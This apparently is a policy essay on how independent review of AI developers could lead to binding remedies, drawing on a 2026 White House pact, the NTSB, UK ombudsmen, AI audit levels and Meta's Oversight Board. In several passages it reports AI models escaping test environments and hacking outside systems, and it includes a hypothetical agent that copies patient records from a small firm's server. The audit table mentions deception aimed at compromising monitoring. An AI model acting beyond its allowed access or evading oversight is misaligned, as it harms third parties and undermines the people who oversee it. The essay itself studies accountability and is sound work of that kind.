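# How independent review of AI developers could produce binding remedies

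## What reviewers of AI developers can do now, and the steps from finding to remedy

Independent review of an AI developer, meaning a company that builds and releases advanced AI models, is examination by people whom its management does not control. The reviewer may be an auditing firm, a specialist evaluator, a government laboratory, a committee of the company's board or a regulator. Most reviewers can test a model or inspect a company's safeguards and report what they learned, but very few can make the company act on the report. A person harmed by an AI system may therefore get an accurate account of what went wrong and nothing else. Development banks, the social media company Meta and the parties to international arbitration have faced versions of this problem, and their experience is the closest thing to evidence on how a reviewer's findings lead to remedies.

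### The White House pact of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed a pact at the White House that includes a promise of outside review. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted its text on Truth Social under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general and does not describe how capable the models are.

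Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. xAI now belongs to SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), so later lists of the six companies name SpaceX instead.

The pact is one page long, plus signatures, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of its terms. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems. (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which models reached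 computers outside the test environment.) An internal team is to check that the controls work and that the problems it finds are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator is also to assess the controls. An independent board committee is to receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company deals with the problems they report.

The September text set no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to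 "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing an engagement letter on 30 December, with the audit itself a year away.

A signatory that breaks the pact faces no penalty under it. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, Duball reports, and the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", though watching a company does not in itself penalize it. A company that missed the December date would presumably be embarrassed and lose some favor in Washington, which might well be enough to make it comply. But those consequences are unwritten and depend on the administration's attitude.

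The signatories left room for firmer rules, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Amodei stressed to reporters that the pact was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as more or less finished. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the pact as a path towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered.

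### Who reviews developers today

What a reviewer may do depends mostly on who let it in.

Auditors and evaluators whom the developer hires work under a contract that determines what they can see and who reads their report. Unless the contract requires the developer to act on their advice, the developer can ignore it. An auditor who objects can usually do little more than withhold approval or resign.

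Government testing institutes have state backing but, in the United States, surprisingly little power over developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release under agreements with their developers. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* names three companies that have agreed to share early versions, including Microsoft, which did not sign the September pact. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers more generally for early access. The final version cut the period for this voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the order as continuing the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, with more emphasis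 now on cybersecurity and national security.

The administration has also kept the details of this review private. Fortune (2026) reported that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers and that officials do not plan to publish the thresholds. Forlini (2026) found in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies knows the framework. Outsiders therefore have little way of telling whether a given company passed, failed or did not take part.

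A board committee can give management instructions, which no hired auditor can do. But its members are directors, who owe their duty to the company before anyone its models may harm. Some developers have added safety committees or trusts with special powers.

Regulators can act without a developer's invitation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, California and New York have begun to impose governance, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers of the most advanced models. Some reformers would add private verifiers licensed by the government. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and Trump opposes federal legislation. Courts can act only when somebody sues. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

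### From a finding to a remedy

On the day of the White House signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some staff had anticipated trouble but evidently could not get anyone to act on their warnings. The same thing can happen to an outside reviewer, and a few terms help identify exactly where a warning or complaint stalled.

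A finding is a review body's conclusion about what happened and whether anyone broke a rule. A recommendation is an action that the reviewer proposes and the organisation may refuse. A binding decision is a ruling that the organisation has a duty to carry out under a law, a contract or its own charter. A remedy is an action that stops, repairs or compensates for a harm, or prevents it from happening again. Enforcement makes an unwilling party comply, through means such as fines, court orders, seizure of assets or exclusion from a market. A company that "accepts the findings" agrees with the reviewer's conclusions but may not have committed to doing anything about them.

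Between a complaint and a remedy that can be relied on there are six steps:

1. A review body admits the case, which means it agrees that the matter is one it may examine.
2. It makes a finding.
3. It orders an action, or recommends one.
4. Somebody carries the action out.
5. Somebody checks.
6. Failure has a consequence.

In a hypothetical case, Maria runs a small firm that handles online bookings for dental practices. A developer is testing an AI agent on a network that the developer believes is isolated. The agent finds a way onto the internet, enters Maria's server and copies the appointment records of 4,000 patients. Maria traces the intrusion to the developer and complains to the panel that the developer set up to review its safety.

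The panel's rules may allow complaints only from customers. Maria has never bought anything from the developer, so the panel would reject her complaint under such rules. If the panel does take the case, it needs the test logs, which only the developer holds. If the developer deletes logs after thirty days, or if its agreement with the panel excludes internal test systems, the panel cannot establish what happened and makes no finding. The agent may also still be online while the case is pending. A panel that can issue an interim measure, a temporary order that prevents further harm during a case, could have the test network disconnected on the first day.

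Suppose the panel gets the logs and concludes that the agent copied the records and that the developer broke its own rule on isolating tests. Many reviews would end there, with an accurate report published but 4,000 records still on the developer's disks. A panel with a wider mandate would also name remedies: disconnecting the test network, deleting the records, paying Maria's costs for investigating the break-in and notifying the patients, and inspecting the isolation of every future test before it starts. The developer must comply with all four if the decision is binding, but if they are only recommendations, it can adopt the cheap ones and decline to pay Maria's costs.

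A default rule settles what happens if nobody acts on a ruling. If an unanswered recommendation lapses, the developer can defeat Maria's claim by ignoring it, just as it could by refusing. She benefits from inaction if the ruling instead takes effect after sixty days unless the board votes to reject it.

The developer then has to carry out the remedy. An engineer might delete the main copy of the records but forget the backup, while the finance department waits for the insurer, and the developer might announce in good faith that it has complied. Only someone with access to the backup could discover the mistake, and a panel whose mandate ended with its report has no one to send. If an inspector does find the records six months later but the panel can only write a second report, Maria is no better off than she was after the first. The developer would have a good reason to search its backups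 before anyone asked if a penalty accrued from the deadline, or if Maria could sue for the unpaid sum as a debt.

The White House pact covers the middle of these steps but not the first or the last. The external auditor makes findings about the controls. The board committee is supposed to see that managers fix the problems the auditor identifies, which amounts to ordering the work and checking it. The four layers don't give someone in Maria's position a way to bring a case, and a company faces no consequences if its committee ignores the problems.

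### Binding and obeyed

People often confuse whether a ruling is legally binding with whether the organisation obeys it. A lawyer can settle the first question by reading the statute, contract or charter, but settling the second requires checking what the organisation did.

Whether a remedy is binding and whether it is carried out are separate questions. A court judgment against a company with no money is fully binding, but the winner gets nothing. A surveyor's advice to mend a roof isn't binding, yet many owners follow it. Similarly, if all six companies in the September pact hire auditors by 31 December, they will have kept a promise that nobody could have enforced. Trump confused the two questions when he used the phrase "morally binding", because he was using a legal word for a prediction that the companies would do as they promised.

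The usual measure of obedience is the compliance rate, the share of rulings or recommendations that an organisation carries out. This rate can mislead because it ignores how much each ruling matters. A panel that asks twenty times for better documentation and gets it nineteen times has a rate of 95%, but it has probably prevented much less harm than a panel that orders ten unsafe products off the market and succeeds with six, a rate of 60%. The rate also leaves out complaints that the panel refused to admit, as in the version where Maria was not a customer. And it depends on who does the counting, since a developer reporting on itself would have recorded full compliance despite the forgotten backup.

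Legal force makes the most difference when an organisation would rather not comply, since a willing one does much the same thing whether it receives advice or an order. The case for binding power in AI therefore depends on how often reviewers will want something that developers do not. Such disagreements are most likely over expensive measures, such as delaying a release or withdrawing a model that customers already pay for.

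There are three main positions on what should follow a finding. The first is that reviewers should report and recommend, and that publicity and persuasion will change developers' minds. The second is that a developer should commit in advance, by contract or in its charter, to carry out what an outside body decides. The third is that developers will act against their own interests only if law and liability compel them to. This is roughly the view of Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes responding to the pact with a call for "robust legal liability" and regulation.

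## The case for review that reports and recommends

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes, derailments and pipeline explosions, can recommend safety changes but cannot order them. By its own count, regulators and companies usually follow its recommendations. The case for giving AI reviewers the same role is that a reviewer that cannot give orders may learn more and report sooner than one that can, and may win changes that a company would fight in court if ordered to make them.

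### What a reviewer gains by not giving orders

An engineer who knows that an investigator can fine her employer has good reason to answer narrowly, with a lawyer beside her. If the investigator can only write a report, she risks less by being candid, though some risk remains because regulators and plaintiffs read reports too. The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government departments and the National Health Service in England, cannot order a remedy, but it doesn't have to rely on candour. Karl Banister, the deputy ombudsman, told a June hearing that his office has "extraordinarily wide powers to get information" and in return keeps its investigations strictly private (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's investigations into the Charity Commission*, 2026). Anyone copying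 this model for AI would need to copy those powers, which a hired auditor has only if the contract grants them.

A reviewer with no regulatory power has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation in 1974 largely for this reason, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The separation mattered after a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024. The NTSB found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane. It blamed Boeing's training and oversight of factory workers, but it also named the Federal Aviation Administration, which would have found it harder to report that its own audits had failed to make Boeing fix a recurring problem.

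The standard of proof can be lower, too. Before a court makes a company pay, it has to find the company at fault, on evidence that both sides have had a chance to challenge. The NTSB only has to determine a "probable cause", and it can recommend a fix before it has done so. In February 2025 a Learjet landing in Scottsdale, Arizona, left the runway and hit a parked jet, killing the Learjet's captain. By October the NTSB had found that routine checks could easily miss a wrongly assembled pin in the landing gear. It issued recommendations to the FAA while the investigation was still open, without having to prove that any mechanic had been negligent.

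Advice can therefore come quickly. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations on keeping helicopters away from landing planes 37 days later, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. By then, a lawsuit over the crash would barely have begun. Other safety changes have come more slowly. The NTSB's final report, a year after the crash, contained 50 recommendations. Six months after that, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was no closer to addressing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

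Under a duty to comply or explain, an organisation may refuse a recommendation but must give its reasons in public, which is meant to deter refusals. American transport law has a similar requirement. When the NTSB gives up on a recommendation to a federal transport agency, it must publish a summary of the agency's response and its own reasons for finding that response inadequate. One recommendation it gave up on in 2025 had asked the FAA to bring all air tours in powered aircraft under a single set of national standards. The FAA answered that its interpretation of the term "aerial work" served aviation safety, and that it had extended a rule on safety management systems to more operators. The NTSB replied that such systems were no substitute for standards. Anyone can now read the exchange and judge who had the better argument. But the FAA had used much the same wording about "aerial work"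 to answer two other recommendations, and it's hard to see what harm any of the three refusals did to the agency.

### How often organisations take the advice

Organisations have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed since 1967. This rate is cumulative, so a single year has little effect on it. If all 125 of the closures in 2025 had been refusals, it would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate between 80.5% and 82.5% in every year from 1988 to 2008, but that narrow range doesn't show that compliance was equally steady from year to year.

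In fact the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable that year and 12 as unacceptable, a rate of 90%. "Acceptable" includes alternatives that the NTSB considered good enough. The agency counts closures by recipient, so one recommendation to three railroads can produce three closures. (A separate web page, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, gives 67 and 9 for the same year.)

A bigger problem is that the rate counts only recommendations that the NTSB has closed, and closing one usually takes several years. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with responses that the NTSB considered unacceptable, including 60 to the FAA and 62 to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. None of these counts as a refusal yet. Journalists who looked at individual regulators found worse records. InvestigateTV and the Arnolt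 Center's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had ended either in unacceptable action or in a replacement recommendation after another crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) gives a journalism center's count that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on five of 81 recommendations.

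The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, defines the acceptance rate as the share of proposals that get a positive reply. Institutions have up to six months to follow up on some proposals, so the rate in the Ombudsman's report on 2025 covers cases that closed in 2024. Institutions accepted 89% of proposed "solutions", which outline a way to settle a particular case, and 78% of suggestions for improvement. Overall, they cooperated satisfactorily in 72% of instances. If the 72% is an average over all proposals, then formal recommendations, the only other kind, must have been accepted less than 72% of the time.

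A rate based on replies can miss failures, because a positive reply doesn't always lead to action, but it can also miss successes that come later. In 2016, the European Ombudsman began a major inquiry into the European Commission's dealings with tobacco lobbyists, and in 2025 it praised the Commission's measures.

The UK ombudsman has the highest compliance rate, which Banister put at "well over 99%" of reports. At a March hearing, recorded in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026), chief executive Rebecca Hilsenrath explained that staff check by asking the organisation what it will do to prevent a repetition, then asking six months later whether it did it. The rate covers only cases that get as far as a recommendation, and few do. A critics' group quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary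 papers, points out that 722 cases received a detailed investigation in 2024–25, under 2% of the year's complaint decisions. A minister also told Parliament in February that the government keeps no central record of the ombudsman's recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026), so nobody can check the figure against the government's own files.

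Wales has a separate ombudsman, the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, whose *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives a comparable figure of 69%. This is the share of recommendations due in the year that public bodies complied with "in line with the target set", which is a stricter test than whether they complied eventually. The thirty-point gap therefore probably overstates the difference in compliance between Welsh and English bodies.

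### Two refusals in Britain

A 99% compliance rate can still include the refusal of a very expensive recommendation. In March 2024 the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising. The ombudsman recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each, which would have cost between £3.5 billion and £10.5 billion if every woman born in that decade had received one. According to *The Ombudsman's Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025), the government apologised in December 2024 but did not accept the recommendations in full. It refused to make the payments.

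Ministers reconsidered the case and announced the same decision on 29 January 2026. The ombudsman, Paula Sussex, welcomed their apology and their admission that the department had been at fault, but said she was disappointed that they had qualified the admission and rejected the remedy, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). In late April the minister Torsten Bell stood by the decision in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). The ombudsman has been working with the government on an action plan to prevent similar failures, but the plan was still a draft at the start of April, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, PHSO Ombudsman and Chair on follow-up written evidence* (2026). In June Hilsenrath still listed the case as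 one of two recent failures to comply. The women had a well-known national campaign behind them and the government had conceded much of the finding, so publicity was about as likely to work as it ever is, but the government chose to accept the embarrassment rather than pay.

Publicity achieved more in the other case on Hilsenrath's list, which involved much less money. Also in March 2024, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman found that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had mishandled two safeguarding complaints. One concerned a trafficking victim in a relationship with the chair of a charity, and the other historic sexual abuse. The Commission paid both complainants, but the ombudsman said it did not address all the failings. In March 2025 the ombudsman decided to lay the reports before Parliament, a step it has taken only about 11 times. The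 Commission went to court to prevent this.

A judge refused the Charity Commission's claim on 6 March 2026, and the Commission then agreed to appoint an independent reviewer (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from Karl Banister, Deputy PHSO Ombudsman on the Special Reports*, 2026). In July, after a report by Parliament's Committee of Privileges, the Commission's chair apologised unreservedly for the lawsuit (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Charity Commission for England and Wales to Chair*, 2026). So an advisory body got a hostile organisation to act, but it took two years and the backing of both a court and Parliament, which an AI evaluator that posts its report on a website doesn't have.

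### Auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for advisory review of AI developers. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would give a full report, with conclusions and recommendations, to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

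The plan covers the whole company because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's main chatbot is well controlled but never see an internal model with much wider permissions.

How much an outsider should rely on an audit depends on what the auditor saw, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

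| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and of decisions; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
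| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; any process or decision; all relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; short-notice inspections by several separate teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

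Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they judged that auditors could already work at the first level and could reach the second by around mid-2026, and that the third and fourth might be possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so a clean report gives very little assurance about a developer that means to deceive them. The companies in the White House pact have until 31 December to hire an auditor. Hiring one for a three-week test of one model would presumably meet that deadline, just as hiring one for a year of interviews and log checks would.

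Good access is of limited use if the auditor is afraid of losing the client. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the companies they examine, and people who move between auditors and developers to face waiting periods. They also say payment should not depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Other industries treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. That limit may be hard to meet in a field with so few clients. At the third level, they say, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. They hoped for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Under the pact, each company is to hire its own auditor by the same date.

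Advisory review of AI companies can still lead to changes. In October 2026 the evaluator METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI extended it. A recommendation to delay a profitable model would have been a harder test of advisory review. In the Just Security article *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board credits the board's tracking of Meta's replies to its advice with creating public accountability, but wants AI companies to accept binding decisions as well.

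### Do reviewers ask only for what they will get?

A reviewer that depends on an organisation's consent is tempted to recommend only what the organisation was already willing to do. Its acceptance rate would then be high because it left out the recommendations the organisation would have rejected.

The best evidence that this happens comes from the UK ombudsman's staff. Hilsenrath told MPs in March that a recommendation is at present "generally driven by the organisation itself". In one of the Charity Commission cases, the ombudsman first recommended a review by somebody outside the Commission, then changed the recommendation after a confidential mediation to allow an insider. Banister told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that, with hindsight, he would not have made the change, since the parties ended up with what his office had originally recommended.

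A made-up example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose a developer ought to make 100 changes, 60 of them easy and 40 hard, and would agree to 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. A bold reviewer recommends all 100 and gets 57 easy changes and 8 hard ones, an acceptance rate of 65%. A cautious reviewer recommends only the 60 easy changes and gets 57, which is a higher acceptance rate (95%) but 8 fewer changes. If the developer had been planning to make 40 of those easy changes anyway, the bold reviewer was responsible for 25 changes and the cautious reviewer for 17.

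Defenders of advisory review can reasonably reply that talking to an organisation before making a recommendation often improves it, because the organisation knows its own systems better than a visitor does. Sussex described "a lot of back and forth", especially with hospital trusts, before the two sides agree on what must be done and what can be. Banister attributes the high compliance to the care his office puts into investigations. If a hospital carries out a reform it would never have considered without the complaint, the ombudsman has influenced the hospital, no matter who drafted the recommendation.

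Some reviewers also clearly ask for more than they expect to get. The NTSB repeats recommendations that others have not acted on, including five in its report on the Alaska Airlines door plug. The UK ombudsman almost certainly expected resistance when it recommended billions of pounds in pension compensation.

Acceptance rates can also understate influence, because they leave out changes made before any formal recommendation. In 2025 the NTSB counted 356 "safety actions", which are improvements its work prompted without a formal recommendation. That is about three times the number of recommendations it closed as acceptable. For example, after a light rail vehicle in Pennsylvania overran its stopping point and hit a bumping post, the operator cut approach speeds at end-of-line stations from 15 mph to 5. Acceptance rates for AI audits would miss such changes too, since Brundage and colleagues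 expect companies to be able to fix problems before the auditor publishes.

Selection is probably a serious problem for the UK ombudsman's 99% and a smaller one for the NTSB's 82%, because many of the NTSB's requests have publicly gone unanswered or been refused. Measuring it properly would require records that review bodies seldom publish. The most useful would be the reviewer's draft recommendations from before the organisation saw them, and the changes the organisation was already planning at that point. A cost estimate for each recommendation would also help. If organisations carry out expensive recommendations almost as often as cheap ones, the reviewer is changing their decisions. If acceptance falls sharply as the cost rises, the overall rate mainly reflects how many cheap changes the reviewer asked for.

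Researchers would also need to know whether the failure happened again, and how often such failures recurred in similar organisations that nobody had reviewed. The UK ombudsman plans to start asking whether its recommendations have improved the service, which would answer part of this. AI auditors could go further with little extra work by lodging their draft recommendations with an outsider before showing them to the developer, much as Brundage and colleagues already suggest that auditors register their tests before seeing results. Comparing reviewed organisations with unreviewed ones is harder, because only six companies signed the pact and all of them are supposed to have auditors. The fairest comparison may be between systems inside one company, with the auditor choosing at random which to examine first.

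## The case for developers binding themselves to an outside body

A developer that expects to dislike some future advice can promise now to follow it. It could sign a contract, or change its own rules, so that an outside body's decision takes effect whether or not its managers at the time agree. The fullest proposals of this kind come from members of Meta's Oversight Board, which has ruled since 2020 on which posts Facebook and Instagram should remove or restore. *Tying Tech to the Mast*, by board member Nossel (2026), draws on her time there to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens and told them to ignore him if he asked for release. A developer's staff usually can't ignore its managers, so somebody outside the company has to be able to hold it to the promise.

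### What the Oversight Board's members ask for

In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for legislation and for more self-governance by the industry. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, replied with an account of what that self-governance should contain. They agree that laws are necessary but expect them to arrive late, because companies will have moved on to new technology by the time legislators respond to the old. They therefore want standing bodies that decide specific cases about whether a company has kept to its stated values. Each body would have at least:

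- funding that the company cannot take back
- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause
- standards that the company cannot change whenever they become inconvenient
- published decisions that give reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change, and a duty to act
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both.

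Yoshino and Lemos also want the body to control its own membership. Staggered terms help protect it from a hostile chief executive. If nine members serve three years each and three leave every year, replacing a majority takes two years, and even then the chief executive doesn't choose the replacements.

The funding condition is harder to meet, and the Oversight Board itself doesn't meet it. Meta cut the board's funding this year and has told members that it may stop paying after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*.

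Outside standards matter because developers' own rules may be too thin to apply. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) reports that Meta had just over three pages of rules for its AI, compared with roughly 80 for social media. OpenAI's guidelines ran to just over 1,000 words. The paper proposes that reviewers use international human rights law, as the Oversight Board does. The Board first asks whether Meta followed its own rule, then whether the rule respects human rights. It might reject a rule, for example, if users had no notice of it or if it restricted far more speech than necessary.

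That method would suit a complaint that a chatbot had defamed someone or refused to discuss a lawful political party. It would help Maria much less. She owns the dental booking firm whose server an escaped AI agent entered. Human rights law protects her patients' privacy but gives little guidance on how a developer should isolate a test network, so a panel hearing her case would also need technical standards. Carozza and Nossel also want people who use chatbots to be able to object to harmful content, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. Maria never used the developer's product, so a right of appeal limited to users would exclude her.

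On 1 October, two days after the White House signing, the Oversight Board addressed AI companies in an open letter. Its *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) calls for an oversight body with a diverse membership and independence from the companies it reviews, and warns against that body working in isolation, according to a brief summary by Sina Finance (2026). Professional evaluators had made some similar demands two weeks earlier. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. Those conditions protect an evaluator's freedom to reach and publish an unwelcome finding. Yoshino and Lemos want that freedom too, but they also want some of the resulting decisions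 to bind the company.

Yoshino, Lemos, Carozza and Nossel all sit on the Oversight Board, which they offer as a model, and Carozza is its co-chair. They know from experience where a company resists, but they also have a stake in whether developers adopt that model. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. Its only funder is losing interest. Its members say that Meta has obeyed every binding ruling and adopted about three-quarters of their recommendations at least in part, but the three-quarters figure is the Board's own count.

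### Earlier designs for ethics boards

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, who had no seat on the Board, had already worked through many of the same choices in *How to design an AI ethics board*, which first appeared in 2023. They set out options for such a board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision-making and resources, but did not recommend a single design. A board inside the company would get information more easily, but managers could dismiss its members or close it. An external board would be more independent and could bind the company by contract. For that reason, they expected few companies to agree to one.

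Earlier company advisory bodies offer discouraging examples. Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the plan, but the members had no power to block it. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) similarly expected public-interest teams inside AI companies to be largely ineffective unless they were independent.

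Yoshino and Lemos are more prescriptive than Schuett and his co-authors but say less about enforcement. Schuett's earlier paper points out that a company can have a legal duty to obey its ethics board even when the board has no legal means of enforcing that duty.

### Who could take the developer to court

Suppose the panel in Maria's case orders the developer to disconnect its test network and pay the $40,000 she spent investigating the break-in, and the developer refuses to do either. Who can sue depends on the legal instrument that was supposed to make the order binding.

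The directors must also have had the power to adopt the instrument. In American company law, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. Courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed business decision, so directors can usually make an expensive promise if they believe it will help the company, for instance by winning customers' trust. They have less freedom to hand their decisions to someone else. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and many other large American companies, puts the board in charge unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A contract that let an outside panel make any major decision would therefore be open to challenge, but one that covered only releases of models that had failed a specified test would be safer.

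**A charter for the panel.** The developer could publish a document that sets out the panel's powers and promises to obey its decisions. On its own, that document is a company policy, so neither Maria nor the panel could normally sue to enforce it. A consumer-protection agency might treat a broken promise as deceptive, and investors who had relied on it might claim that the company misled them, but those cases would be about a false statement and would probably leave the network connected. Directors' duties hardly limit such a charter, because the directors can repeal it at their next meeting.

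The developer could put money in a trust whose trustees must spend it on running the panel, as Meta does for the Oversight Board. If the developer tried to take back money it had given irrevocably, the trustees could sue. If the trustees misspent the money, the person the trust document appoints to enforce its purpose could sue them. Neither lawsuit would help Maria, because this kind of trust funds the panel without obliging the developer to obey the panel.

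Permanent funding is also expensive. A panel that cost $30 million a year would need about $750 million to run indefinitely on a 4% return, compared with $90 million to run for three years. Directors must be able to justify the gift as reasonable for the company, which is presumably easier with the smaller sum. A trust can hold voting shares as well as money, as Anthropic's does, but its trustees choose directors and don't rule on complaints like Maria's.

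Under a **contract with an arbitration clause**, the developer agrees with the panel, or with the trust behind it, to carry out the panel's decisions. If the developer refuses, the other party can take the dispute to a private arbitrator and ask a court to turn the arbitrator's award into a judgment.

The arbitrator might award the panel almost nothing. Schuett and his co-authors note that a company that breaks a contract typically has to pay compensation rather than do what it promised, and the panel loses no money when a test network stays online. The contract could fix a sum in advance, perhaps $50,000 for each day of delay, although American courts reject such sums if they look like a punishment rather than a fair estimate of the harm. It could also allow the arbitrator to order the company to disconnect the network. Either way, the panel has to be willing to sue the company that funds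 it.

Directors can sign such a contract if its scope is narrow enough. Since 2024, Delaware law has also expressly allowed a company to promise its stockholders that it will restrict its own actions or get someone's approval before acting. A contract with a trust that owned a single share might therefore be more likely to hold up in court than one with an outsider who owned none, though the directors would still have to meet their duties when they signed it.

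**Rights for third parties to sue.** A contract can let people who never signed it enforce it. Companies often exclude this, but a developer could extend the right to anyone the panel rules in favour of. Maria could then sue for her $40,000 without waiting for the panel to act. She would find it harder to get the network disconnected, because a judge would first ask whether money was enough. Unless they had agreed not to, the developer and the panel could also amend the contract to remove her right, at least until she had relied on it or gone to court.

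The number of claimants would worry directors. The agent copied the records of 4,000 patients, and awarding $500 to each would cost $2 million. Capping the total paid for each incident would make the promise easier for directors to defend, but some people would not receive their full award after a large incident.

**A provision in the corporate constitution.** A company's certificate of incorporation is its founding legal document. (Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for the separate set of principles it wrote for its model Claude. Yoshino and Lemos, citing Nossel, complain that nothing enforces those principles.) Delaware law lets the certificate give some of the directors' powers to someone else, so this is the most direct way to hand an outside panel a decision such as whether to release a model. If the developer then released a model over the panel's objection, a stockholder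 could ask a court to stop it, but Maria could not unless she owned shares.

Under the Delaware statute, anyone who receives directors' powers through the certificate also takes on directors' duties, so a panel with a veto might have to put the company's interests before Maria's. The problem is smaller in a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

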